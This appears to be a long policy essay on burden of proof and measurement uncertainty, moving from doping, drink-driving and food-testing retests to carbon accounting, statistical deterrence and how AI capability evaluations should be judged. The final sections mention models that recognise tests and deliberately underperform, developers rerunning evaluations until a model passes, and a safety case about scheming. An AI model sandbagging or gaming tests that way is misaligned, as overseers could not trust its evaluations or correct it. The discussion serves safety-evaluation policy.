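### The athlete's B sample

Collectors divide an athlete's urine or blood between two sealed containers, A and B. The laboratory tests the A sample and keeps the B sample in case of a dispute. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021), the athlete and up to two representatives may watch staff open the B sample. If the B sample doesn't confirm the A sample's finding, the test counts as negative and the laboratory has to investigate why the results differ.

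For substances the body makes, such as growth hormone, the B result must also exceed the threshold, though it needn't match the A result. For threshold substances the body doesn't make, such as the cannabis marker carboxy-THC, the laboratory only has to find the substance in the B sample and needn't measure how much there is. If an athlete's A result is 181 ng/ml, just over the decision limit of 180, the B sample would therefore confirm the violation even if it contained only 120 ng/ml.

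Suppose an athlete's true level is exactly at the threshold of 150 and the laboratory's standard uncertainty is 15. The A result exceeds 180 about 2.3% of the time, and the B sample does not lower that risk. If the B result also had to exceed 150, and its error was independent of the A result's, the risk would halve to 1.1%. The laboratory would still catch 91% of athletes whose true level is 200, the same as now. Requiring both results to exceed 180 would cut the risk to 0.05%, but the laboratory would catch only 83% of those athletes. Requiring the B result to exceed 150 looks better than WADA's rule, at least for substances that don't break down in storage.

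WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), which takes effect in January, keeps the rule that a test counts as negative if the B sample is negative. It warns that a negative B sample doesn't necessarily mean the A result was wrong, because the substance may have degraded.

Both versions normally require the same laboratory to test both samples. This makes the results easy to compare, but a miscalibrated instrument could bias both results against the athlete. WADA relies on other checks to find such errors, including regular proficiency tests of its laboratories. Athletes can't use a negative hair or nail test to rebut a positive urine or blood test. The swimmer Shayna Jack's hair test could support her claim that she hadn't doped intentionally, but under this rule it couldn't overturn the finding.

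A laboratory may repeat a confirmation test, for instance when the first attempt was inconclusive, and the repeat cancels the earlier result. In principle, the laboratory could keep repeating the test until it got a positive result. The 2027 standard makes this harder to hide by requiring the laboratory to document its reasons for repeating a test in the athlete's case file.

### Replacement specimens for drivers

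A British driver who gives blood can have part of it tested independently. Under the *Road Traffic Offenders Act* (1988), if the driver asks for a share, prosecutors can't use the laboratory's result unless the specimen was divided when the driver gave it and the driver received the other part. The driver has more control than an athlete, but this rule doesn't specify how a court should combine two different results.

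Suppose the police laboratory's average is 87 mg, which it reports as not less than 81 after deducting 6 mg, and the driver's laboratory gets 84. A court could defend either of two calculations. It could subtract 6 from the average of the two results, 85.5, which leaves 79.5, just under the limit of 80. Or it could reason that 6 mg is three standard deviations for one laboratory, so two independent results justify a deduction of only 4.2 mg. That leaves 81.3, which puts the driver over the limit.

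Until April 2015, drivers in Great Britain whose lower breath reading was no more than 50 µg could also replace it with a blood or urine specimen, and the police could then use neither breath reading (*Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*, 2015). Parliament introduced this right in the early 1980s, when evidential breath machines were new and many people doubted them.

The replacement specimen was often taken much later than the breath test. At the official ratio, a driver who blew 42 µg had about 97 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood. At a typical rate of 15 mg an hour, that would fall to 86 mg in about 40 minutes, which would be too low to prove an offence after the laboratory's deduction. Early research found that about a quarter of replacement specimens were under the limit, nearly all from drivers who would have been over it at the time of the breath test. In one police area with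 medical staff at every major custody centre, virtually all replacement specimens were over the limit. Most of the acquittals had resulted from the delay rather than from faulty breath machines.

Northern Ireland abolished the same right in November 2020, as the Department for Infrastructure's *Minister Mallon clamps down on drink driving* (2020) announced. The *Road Traffic Act* (1988) still requires the police to use the lower of two breath readings, and the charging threshold of 40 µg now provides part of the protection that the replacement specimen gave drivers. A driver whose true breath alcohol is 40 µg is within the blood limit only if their blood holds at most 2,000 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath, which is the case for about one suspect in 200.

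### *California v. Trombetta*

The US Supreme Court ruled in *California v. Trombetta* (1984) that police don't have to keep a driver's breath for a retest. The case concerned four drivers with readings well above 0.10%, the level at which California presumed intoxication. They argued that the police should have preserved breath samples so that drivers could challenge the results. The state had approved a kit that stored breath in a metal tube for later analysis on a different instrument, but the kit couldn't capture the same breath that the machine had tested.

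The Court ruled unanimously against the drivers. It held that the police must preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before they destroyed it and the defendant couldn't reasonably get comparable evidence elsewhere. The justices thought a preserved sample would almost always confirm the reading. Drivers could also inspect the machine and its weekly calibration results, and cross-examine the officer who ran the test.

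This argument is convincing for a high reading but weaker for one near the limit. If the standard uncertainty is 0.004, a driver who tests at 0.102 has about a 36% chance of getting a result below 0.10 on an independent retest, while a driver who tests at 0.15 has almost no chance. The Court was also reassured by California's rule that two readings had to agree within 0.02. But 0.02 is a fifth of the limit, so the rule would accept readings of 0.095 and 0.115. The calibration records were a better argument because they can reveal a bias that would also affect a second test on the same machine. The Court left states free to adopt stricter safeguards.

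### Second opinions and the referee analyst

EU food law gives companies the right to a *second expert opinion* at their own expense. This always includes having another qualified expert review the documents behind the official result. Where practical, a company can also ask inspectors to take enough material for another test. Whether this is practical depends partly on how quickly the food spoils and how evenly the hazard is spread through it.

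A company can use the right to a retest only if it knows that inspectors have taken a sample. In *Steffensen*, decided by the European Court of Justice in 2003, German inspectors had taken sausages from shops on six occasions between 1997 and 1999. Each time they left a second sample at the shop, but none reached the manufacturer or Joachim Steffensen, its product supervisor. Shops generally kept such samples for only a month. The laboratories reported that the sausages were of lower quality than the label claimed, and the local authority fined Steffensen 500 marks.

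Germany and Denmark argued that manufacturers could require shops by contract to notify them. The Court replied that a right that depends on a contract isn't guaranteed, and it let the manufacturer rely directly on the EU directive. It left the German court to decide whether Steffensen still had a real opportunity to challenge the laboratory results, and required that court to exclude them if using them would make the hearing unfair. This protects the accused better than *Trombetta*, because few defendants could show that an untested sample was obviously useful to them.

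Irish inspectors who take food for a possible prosecution divide it into three parts where practicable, according to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Guidance for Food Business Operators Supervised by the Health Service Executive* (2024). The official laboratory tests one part, the company gets another, and the inspector keeps the third for a different official laboratory in case of a dispute. The authorities can act immediately against a health risk while a dispute continues.

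Britain has a permanent referee for such disputes, the Government Chemist. The *Food Safety Act* (1990) lets officers buy or take samples, and regulations under it provide for a similar three-way split. If the local authority's analyst and the trader's analyst disagree, the retained part can go to the Government Chemist, who is independent of both.

Testing a retained part of the original sample can't show whether that sample represented an uneven lot, but taking a new sample gives a bad lot another chance to pass. In the earlier example of pistachios with twice the permitted toxin, a new 20 kg sample would contain no contaminated nut 37% of the time, so a seller who could keep asking for new samples would soon get one that passed.

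### How the combining rule moves the doubt

Suppose an item is exactly at the limit, and therefore lawful, and the authorities use the simple rule. A single test will wrongly find a violation half the time. Requiring two independent results over the limit reduces that risk to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But it also reduces the chance of catching a violator, for example from 80% with one test to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, with two. The table compares this requirement with other rules.

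| Rule for finding a breach | Wrongful findings at the limit | Violators caught |
|---|---|---|
| One result over the limit | 50% | 80% |
| Both of two results over | 25% | 64% |
| All three results over, so any one pass clears the party | 12.5% | 51% |
| First result over, then a referee if the second disagrees | 37.5% | 77% |
| Average of two results over, with both tests always done | 50% | 88% |
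| Average of two results over, with a second test only after a failure | 37.5% | 76% |

Averaging two tests catches more violators than a single test, but only if everyone is tested twice. Under a right to a retest, usually only those who fail get a second test, because nobody who has passed asks for one. The retest therefore gives the regulated party an extra chance to pass, even if the authorities average the results fairly.

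These figures also assume that the tests share no error. If half the variance comes from a shared error, requiring two results over the limit reduces wrongful findings to 33% instead of 25%, and requiring three reduces them to 25% instead of 12.5%.

Authorities that require two results can use a smaller guard band without increasing the risk of wrongful findings. With a limit of 50 and a standard uncertainty of 3, requiring one reading above 54.9 gives the same 5% risk as requiring two readings that are both above 52.3. The two-reading rule detects an item at 55 about 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the single reading. Averaging two readings and acting above 53.5 detects it 76% of the time.

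### The Barr decision and testing until a pass

A company that runs its own tests can give itself more chances to pass than any of these rules allow. If a bad batch of medicine fails each test 80% of the time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five tests and an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten. A developer who reran an AI evaluation until a model scored below a threshold would have the same advantage.

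American drug regulators challenged repeated retesting in *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a case against a generic drug maker. Federal judge Alfred Wolin accepted that one failing result doesn't always mean a batch must be rejected, but he required the company to investigate the failure. The company couldn't keep retesting until a batch passed. It could use a new sample to overturn a failing result only if it had evidence that the original sample was unrepresentative or badly prepared.

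The FDA's guidance on out-of-specification results, issued in 2006 and revised in 2022, gives a procedure for applying these principles. The laboratory first looks for an error, such as a wrong dilution or a faulty instrument. If it finds one, it can discard the result and repeat the test. Otherwise the company also investigates how the factory made the batch, and a second analyst may retest the original sample. The company should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it after seeing the results.

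In one of the FDA's examples, a drug must contain 90 to 110% of its labelled strength. The first result is 89.5%, and seven retests are all close to 99%. If a thorough investigation finds no explanation for the first result, the company may still be able to release the batch, but it has to consider all eight results when deciding.

The FDA is wary of averaging passing and failing results because the average can hide real differences within a batch. Averaging makes sense for two halves of a well-mixed blood specimen because both halves have the same true value, but a patient who takes a weak tablet is not helped by a stronger one elsewhere in the batch.

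### Conditions for a fair retest

A fair retest uses part of the original sample, set aside and sealed before anyone knows the first result. The sample has to be stable enough to keep, or a later test will measure something different, as happened with Britain's replacement blood specimens.

Neither side should control the second laboratory, and ideally its analysts wouldn't know the first result. Even an independent laboratory can have the same bias as the first if it uses the same method or reference material, so a different method is useful where a reliable one exists. Few people would pay for a laboratory analysis to contest a fine of 500 marks, so refunding those whose retest clears them would make the right to a retest more useful.

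The authorities should also set the rule for combining results before the first test, including how many retests they allow and whether the guard band changes. Otherwise each side can argue for whichever calculation favours it, as in the example of the driver with blood results of 87 and 84. The British referee system comes closest to meeting the conditions on the sample and the laboratory, although a court may still have to decide how to interpret conflicting results. A speeding car leaves no sample to retest, so any protection against measurement error has to come from the original reading and its guard band.

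## How each rule changes the incentive to measure well

When the guard band depends on the uncertainty, whoever controls the measurement has a reason to care how uncertain it is. In the factory example, the limit is 50 and the instrument has a standard uncertainty of 3. If inspectors have to prove a breach, they need a reading above 54.9. If the uncertainty doubles to 6, they need one above 59.9, so the range of readings over the limit that carry no penalty grows from about 5 units to about 10.

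If the factory has to prove compliance, the same doubling lowers the highest reading that passes from 45.1 to 40.1. To pass at least 95% of the time, the factory then needs a true value no higher than 30.3, instead of 40.1. If each unit of reduction costs €10,000 a year, going back to the better instrument saves nearly €100,000 a year.

The table gives the chance that the authorities treat a factory as over the limit, for one factory that complies and one that doesn't.

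| Rule | True value 45, uncertainty 3 | True value 45, uncertainty 6 | True value 55, uncertainty 3 | True value 55, uncertainty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 5% | 20% | 95% | 80% |
| Doubt to the regulated party | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 51% | 21% |
| Doubt against the regulated party | 49% | 79% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Under every rule, a worse instrument hurts the lawful factory at 45 and helps the unlawful one at 55, but how much depends on the rule. If inspectors have to prove a breach, the lawful factory gains almost nothing from precision, while the unlawful one more than halves its risk by keeping a bad instrument. If the factories have to prove compliance, a bad instrument hurts the lawful factory a lot and hardly helps the unlawful one.

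A company that gets the benefit of the doubt can exploit it by overstating its uncertainty, choosing a worse method, or not measuring at all. The evidence that companies do these things is uneven.

### Overstating the doubt

There is little evidence that companies overstate their measurement uncertainty. Few have the opportunity, because the police own their instruments, WADA sets one maximum uncertainty for all its laboratories, and European food inspectors use a default value for most pesticides. When a company does supply the figure, a regulator would struggle to show that it was inflated, because a cautious scientist might also round up.

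Companies can also increase doubt about other people's measurements. The American legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that they invest in efforts to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful (Wagner, 2004). If the other side has to prove harm, the added doubt works much like a wider guard band.

### Choosing a cheaper method

Better evidence about the choice of method comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that issues carbon credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries. *Review of monitoring uncertainty requirements in the CDM* (Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014) examined the scheme's ten most-used sets of measurement rules. The rules did not adjust for uncertainty in most of the key quantities, so a developer who met the minimum precision usually earned nothing by measuring better.

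Developers of projects that distributed efficient light bulbs were willing to give up credits to avoid measuring. Early rules required them to sample four groups of at least 100 households and attach meters to the lamps. Two years after the scheme approved one version of these rules, nobody had registered a project under it. A simpler version in 2008 let developers assume that each lamp burned for 3.5 hours a day. It gave them about 30% fewer credits by one estimate, yet 36 of the 42 lamp projects registered by March 2013 used it.

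The cruder method earned these developers fewer credits, so they weren't using it to exploit the doubt. They apparently expected measurement to cost more than it would earn. Most cook-stove projects likewise measured how much fuel it took to boil water in a laboratory, although observing real kitchens for several days might have earned them more. A penalty for uncertainty improves measurement only if the penalty costs more than the better method.

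### Ignorance about toxic products

Not measuring is the best documented of the three behaviours. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, blames it partly on American liability law. People who develop cancer years after exposure to a chemical have to produce research showing that the chemical more likely than not caused it. The manufacturer is better placed to do that research, but a study that finds a risk gives evidence to people who want to sue, and thorough testing doesn't reliably protect the manufacturer from liability. Wagner calls the two halves of this problem "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge".

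Some ignorance about a product's hazards is unavoidable. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would need to dose three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. But a few short laboratory tests can indicate whether a product is likely to be a serious hazard. Wagner objects that courts make the victim responsible for both kinds of missing evidence, even though the manufacturer could easily have run the short tests.

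Wagner cites a 1984 survey in which the US National Research Council estimated the share of substances with no toxicity information. It was 25% for drugs and their ingredients and 38% for pesticides and theirs, both of which generally needed approval before sale. It was about 80% for the 48,523 other chemicals in commerce, which the survey called unregulated. Companies had tested the chemicals they made in large quantities no more often than the rest, even though higher sales make a test easier to pay for.

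These figures suggest that companies test far more when they can't sell a product without testing it, but they don't show that liability law caused the gap. An animal cancer study cost $2–4 million in the 1990s, and customers seldom pay more for a tested product, so many companies would have skipped the tests even if nobody could sue them. The figures are also four decades old, and the EU's REACH regulation has since required safety data for many chemicals.

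### Carbon payments that shrink with uncertainty

Some climate programmes pay less for uncertain results. Under the United Nations framework REDD+, developing countries can earn money by reducing emissions from their forests below a reference level, usually a historical average. *Improving uncertainty in forest carbon accounting for REDD+ mitigation efforts* (Yanai, 2020) compares how several programmes deduct for uncertainty.

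Suppose a country's emissions fall from 100 million tonnes to 80 million, and each figure has an uncertainty of 25%. The 2020 version of a standard called TREES lowered the first figure and raised the second by the uncertainty above 15%, which here is 10%. The country would get credit for 2 million tonnes (90 minus 88) instead of 20 million.

The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, a fund financed mainly by governments, bases its deduction on the uncertainty of the reduction itself. If the errors in the two periods have a correlation of 0.5, that uncertainty is about 23 million tonnes, or 115% of the reduction. The deduction rises in steps to a maximum of 15%, so the same country gets credit for 17 million tonnes.

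In 2014, countries could submit a reference level without quantifying its uncertainty. They have reported more about uncertainty since then, but many of the figures are too low to be credible. One country ran a simulation 10,000 times and reported the uncertainty of the median result, 0.11 million tonnes a year, when the range of plausible results was 8.9 million tonnes. Another applied a national sampling error of 10% to each forest type and then combined the types as if their errors were independent. With 20 equal types, that method reduces the 10% error to 2.2%.

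Butler, Sass and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in REDD+ carbon accounting*, judged only 17% of 23 countries' reports to be correct. Most covered just one or two of five sources of error. A country that reports another source of error gets a larger deduction, which the researchers call a "perverse incentive". When an inspector has to prove a breach, one would instead expect inflated uncertainty.

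Much of the underreporting may come from honest confusion. In the researchers' survey of people who work on these reports, only 12% correctly answered a question about how to read the uncertainty from a simulation. Still, the mistakes saved countries money, and reviewers often accepted implausibly small figures without comment.

Measurement has improved in some countries, which have used programme money to help build up their forest inventories. Neither Yanai nor Butler and colleagues separate the effect of the deductions from that of the funding and training, so it is unclear whether the deductions helped.

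The size of the deduction is a compromise, because a cap on it limits what a country can gain by hiding uncertainty but also what it can gain by reducing it. Neeff (2021) proposes deductions of 9 to 44%, which would make precision more valuable, but warns that deducting from every programme separately could understate forests' overall contribution, because the programmes' errors partly cancel.

### Making a bad product a bad bet

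A company that has to prove its case before it can sell has a reason to run a test, but it may also hope to pass by luck. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, works out how strict a test must be to deter a company that already knows its product doesn't work.

The regulator announces the test in advance. The company then decides whether to pay for a trial, and earns a fixed gain if the product passes. The test's *significance level* is the chance that an ineffective product passes. A company that cares only about its average profit will not run the trial if:

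significance level < cost of the trial / gain from approval

Suppose the trial costs 10 and approval is worth 200. The maker of an ineffective product breaks even if it passes 10/200, or 5%, of the time. If it passes 10% of the time, the maker expects to win 20, an average profit of 10 after paying for the trial. If it passes 4% of the time, the maker expects to win 8 and loses 2 on average. A company whose product works and would pass 80% of the time expects to win 160, so the stricter test hardly discourages it.

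The right significance level depends on the money at stake. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. The drug's maker loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion.

Tetenov's *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) puts the break-even level for an average drug at about 15%, which is the $119 million cost of late-stage trials divided by a gain of $802 million. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the level falls to 2.7%, so a single 5% test would not deter a company from running trials on a useless one. These figures are rough because Tetenov had no data on individual drugs and used average research spending per approved drug as a stand-in for profit.

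This justification for a strict standard rests on the aim of stopping companies from submitting bad products, so unlike Kaplan's formula, it doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other.

The deterrent can fail when a company is unsure about its own product. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, gives the example of a product with a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being a huge success. Its maker expects to profit from a trial, even though the public can expect to lose.

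*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers rewards that grow with the evidence, such as permission to sell a drug more widely. The regulator is the principal and the company is the agent. The evidence is measured by an *e-value*, a score that averages at most 1 if the product is ineffective. If the reward is the cost of the trial multiplied by this score, the maker of an ineffective product can't expect to profit. The 5% test in the example is a special case, with a score of 20 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

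A company that sees results as they come in could stop the trial when they happen to look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design rewards that deter bad products even when companies can do this. The rewards depend on a running score. An ineffective product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If entering the trial costs 10, the regulator could offer a reward of 100 when the score reaches 20 and another 500 when it reaches 100. Each reward adds at most 5 to the expected payout for an ineffective product, so its maker can't expect to profit, no matter when it stops the trial.

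*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) drops the assumption that one test suits every applicant. It describes a menu of contracts designed so that a company's choice reveals what it privately knows about its product. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), Hossain, Chen and Chen model how companies respond to the regulator's significance level and compare the model with data on drug approvals. They find a critical level, and the regulator's errors change in a predictable direction on each side of it.

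### Easy tests and hidden failures

Making the company prove compliance penalises random error but rewards bias in the company's favour. Suppose a factory's true value is 52 and it needs a reading below 45.1 to pass. With a standard uncertainty of 3, it passes about 1% of the time. If it finds a method that reads 10 units too low, it passes about 85% of the time, even though the reported uncertainty is still 3. Weak elicitation biases tests of AI models in the same way.

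Tetenov's deterrent also depends on every trial being expensive. At a 5% level, the maker of an ineffective product needs 20 trials on average to get one pass. If approval is worth 200 and each trial costs 10, the company spends as much on average as it gains. But if a repeat costs 1 and the company can hide its failures, it spends an average of 20 to gain 200.

A single trial can also provide several chances to pass. If a trial costs 10 and examines five outcomes, and each success is worth 200, a 5% level for each outcome gives the maker of a useless product an average profit of 40. The level for each outcome would have to fall to 1% to remove that profit. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that no such correction is necessary if the cost rises in proportion to the number of outcomes.

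*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2023) describes how many companies have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling research on the hazards of their products. Academic researchers face a similar temptation to manipulate evidence, because statistically significant results bring greater rewards. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, Michaillat and McCloskey propose raising the critical value for significance enough to offset the expected manipulation. This restores the intended error rate on average, but it also holds honest researchers to a stricter standard because others manipulate their results.

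A heavy burden can also stop people from doing something useful, as the early rules for light bulbs did. If the significance level is below Tetenov's break-even point, some companies with modestly good products will decide a trial isn't worth the money.

### What each remedy fixes

Giving every laboratory the same allowance, as WADA does, removes the benefit of overstating uncertainty. The allowance has to be lowered as instruments improve, which took years for on-road emissions tests. A fixed allowance also does not address companies that never measure.

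Prescribed methods stop companies from choosing a test that favours them, but they may be too expensive for small projects and can become outdated. A less strict version lets companies choose between measuring and accepting a pessimistic default. The default has to be quite pessimistic, because it attracts companies that would do worse if they measured. For example, if a project's lamps burn for 2 hours a day, a default of 3.5 hours gives it 75% too many credits.

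A register of tests makes it harder for a company to hide failures. The company lists each test before starting it, and the regulator counts a missing result as a failure. If the company registers ten attempts, the regulator can lower the significance level for each from 5% to 0.5%, which keeps the overall chance of a lucky pass just under 5%. Registration doesn't help if the test is too easy.

Independent laboratories can reduce bias, as long as the company doesn't choose the laboratory. If the company does choose, a laboratory that wants more work has a reason to please it. The people who check the results also need to understand uncertainty, and the reviewers of the forest reports often seem not to have understood it.

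None of these measures makes a company start testing if it can sell without any data. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that American courts treat the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, so that nobody would have to prove an injury first. Requiring approval before sale is more direct, and the 1984 survey gives some reason to think it works. But a quarter of the drugs and drug ingredients in that survey had no toxicity information, so regulators also have to check that the tests were done.

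## Which rule fits AI developers

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete more than 20% of a certain kind of dangerous task, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. The developer tests the model on 50 of these tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample and the testers get the model's best work, the score differs from the model's true success rate only by chance.

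A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts on average. It has about a 4.8% chance of 5 or fewer successes and about a 3.1% chance of 16 or more. A developer who has to prove compliance at 95% confidence therefore needs 5 or fewer successes, and a regulator who has to prove a breach at the same confidence needs 16 or more. If the model succeeds 6 to 15 times, neither can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

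That undecided range is wide. If a model's true success rate is 10%, half the limit, its developer can prove compliance only about 62% of the time. For a 95% chance, the true rate must be about 5%. Regulators have a similar problem, because a model with a true rate of 30% reaches the 16 successes needed to prove a violation only 43% of the time.

With 200 tasks, 30 successes or fewer prove compliance and 50 or more prove a breach. The decision limits move from 10% and 32% of the tasks to 15% and 25%.

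| True success rate | Proves compliance, 50 tasks | Proves compliance, 200 tasks | Proves a breach, 50 tasks | Proves a breach, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 62% | 99% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 22% | 55% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 16% | 53% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 43% | 95% |

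The developer of a 10% model has a good reason to pay for the extra 150 tasks if developers bear the burden of proof, but the developer of a 30% model has an equally good reason to stop at 50 tasks if the regulator bears it.

The extra tasks also have to differ enough from each other. If the 200 tasks are 50 themes with four variants each, and results within a theme have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 tasks provide only as much information as 80 independent ones.

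### Errors that more tasks can't remove

Now suppose the model's true rate is 30%, but it completes only 10% of the tasks because of poor elicitation. It wrongly passes 62% of the time with 50 tasks and 99% of the time with 200. The larger test makes this mistake more likely because it measures the 10% rate more precisely without correcting the poor elicitation.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a real case that is worse. On a benchmark of hacking skills, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. With the original tools, it would have had a 96% chance of passing the 50-task test.

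A 20% limit on a model's success rate means little unless the policy also fixes how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent.

A model that recognises the test can produce the same error. If it recognises two-thirds of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails them, a true success rate of 30% again looks like 10%. Barnett and Thiergart think further training could make a model show its full ability where people can supply examples of good answers, but not where its skills exceed human knowledge. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts a demonstrated lack of ability as evidence of safety only if the developer has allowed for deliberate underperformance and for later improvements to the model.

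### The case for burdening developers

The developer controls almost everything that determines the result. It holds the model, picks the tasks, decides how hard the testers try, and can make the measurement more precise by running more tasks. A regulator that had to prove a breach would first need access to all this. The developer is also asking for permission to release a product. If it fails to prove its case, it loses time and sales, which is much less serious than a conviction.

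*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that their activities keep risks below limits the regulators set. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less often than once in 10,000 years. One of the paper's example limits for AI is a 1 in 100,000 risk of biological weapons that threaten global security.

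Nobody could establish a figure like that by counting test results. Even if each test represented the danger accurately, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to reach 95% confidence. Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence about the model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour. They conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would add much to such a case.

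In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also favour affirmative safety, and want limits with enough margin to cover uncertainty in both the risk estimates and the safeguards. Navaie (2026) gives the most general argument, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, whereas safety research has to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent. Navaie argues that because some failures would be irreversible, the burden of proof should be sharply asymmetric, with stronger evidence required for claims that would do more harm if wrong.

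Safety researchers do not yet work to that standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small and one person coded it, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is still below 28%.

A developer who bears the burden of proof must not also choose the limit, or it could raise a 20% limit to 40%. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that developers now set both the thresholds and the standards for judging whether their safeguards are sufficient.

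*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) argues that the companies' scaling policies reverse the normal burden of proof in high-risk industries by presuming that AI is safe until auditors show otherwise. This does not fairly describe Anthropic's policy between October 2024 and February 2026, which required the company to make the case for safety. But Miotti also warned that a company could abandon its limits if it thought a competitor was less careful, and Anthropic has since given much the same reason for no longer committing to make that case unilaterally.

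### Whether anyone can prove an absence

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can prove that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, accuse AI companies of treating a lower bound on a model's ability as an upper bound. If they are right, even a score of 0 out of 200 proves nothing about compliance, and a developer who bears the burden of proof can never meet it. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry about psychiatric commitment and refused to impose a standard of proof that the state might never be able to meet.

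Anyone who wants AI development to continue needs a rule that avoids that outcome, but some critics of the companies would accept it. Miotti, for example, wants a worldwide ban on training models above a certain amount of computing power, except inside one international project.

For misuse by people, the developer can make the narrower claim that no likely attacker could draw out an ability, even if the model has it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer could show this in principle, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But they doubt that current tests are good enough, and testers lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The narrower claim doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, since the model might use abilities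 that no human tester found.

A developer can also set out its argument so that others can challenge it. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both great stealth and a good understanding of its own situation to do such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the clear structure and the decision to publish the tests.

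This structure does give the developer two chances to pass. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the limit, and the errors are independent, a model at the limit on both abilities has an almost 10% chance of passing at least one test. A regulator could bring that back down to 5% by requiring about 97.5% confidence on each test.

Finally, a developer that can't prove compliance can still release the model if it adds safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind did the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning about chemical and biological risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This answers the objection as long as the safeguards work. At higher levels of danger, nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough, so a burden of proof that no developer can meet would amount to a ban.

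### Small developers, open models and careless rivals

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory government vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for vetting but warns against rules so onerous that they deter responsible competitors. A large company can spread the cost of testers and lawyers over more sales than a small one.

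The cost of the testing itself depends mostly on how close the model is to the limit. A score of 0 out of 14 shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 20%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would get that score 87% of the time. Small developers whose models are far below the limit could therefore pass cheaply, especially if the regulator supplied the tasks.

Developers of open models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, have fewer options if they can't prove compliance. They can't rely on filters, because users can remove them, and they can't withdraw the model later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a model's expected harm by a factor for how widely people can use and alter it, and this factor can be higher for open weights than for a public online service. If it were twice as high, an open model would have to be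 half as harmful per unit of exposure to stay under the same limit. The heavier burden on open developers follows from the risk, but it would still keep some useful models from the public.

One objection is that a company that holds back may simply lose customers to a less careful rival. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". They add that companies' thresholds are so hard to compare that one company can weaken its own while appearing to match its competitors.

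This is a good argument against relying on one company's promise, but a weaker one against a law that binds every company in a market. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. A common rule would not bind rivals in countries that don't adopt it.

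### A veto in the government's hands

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut off both models for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

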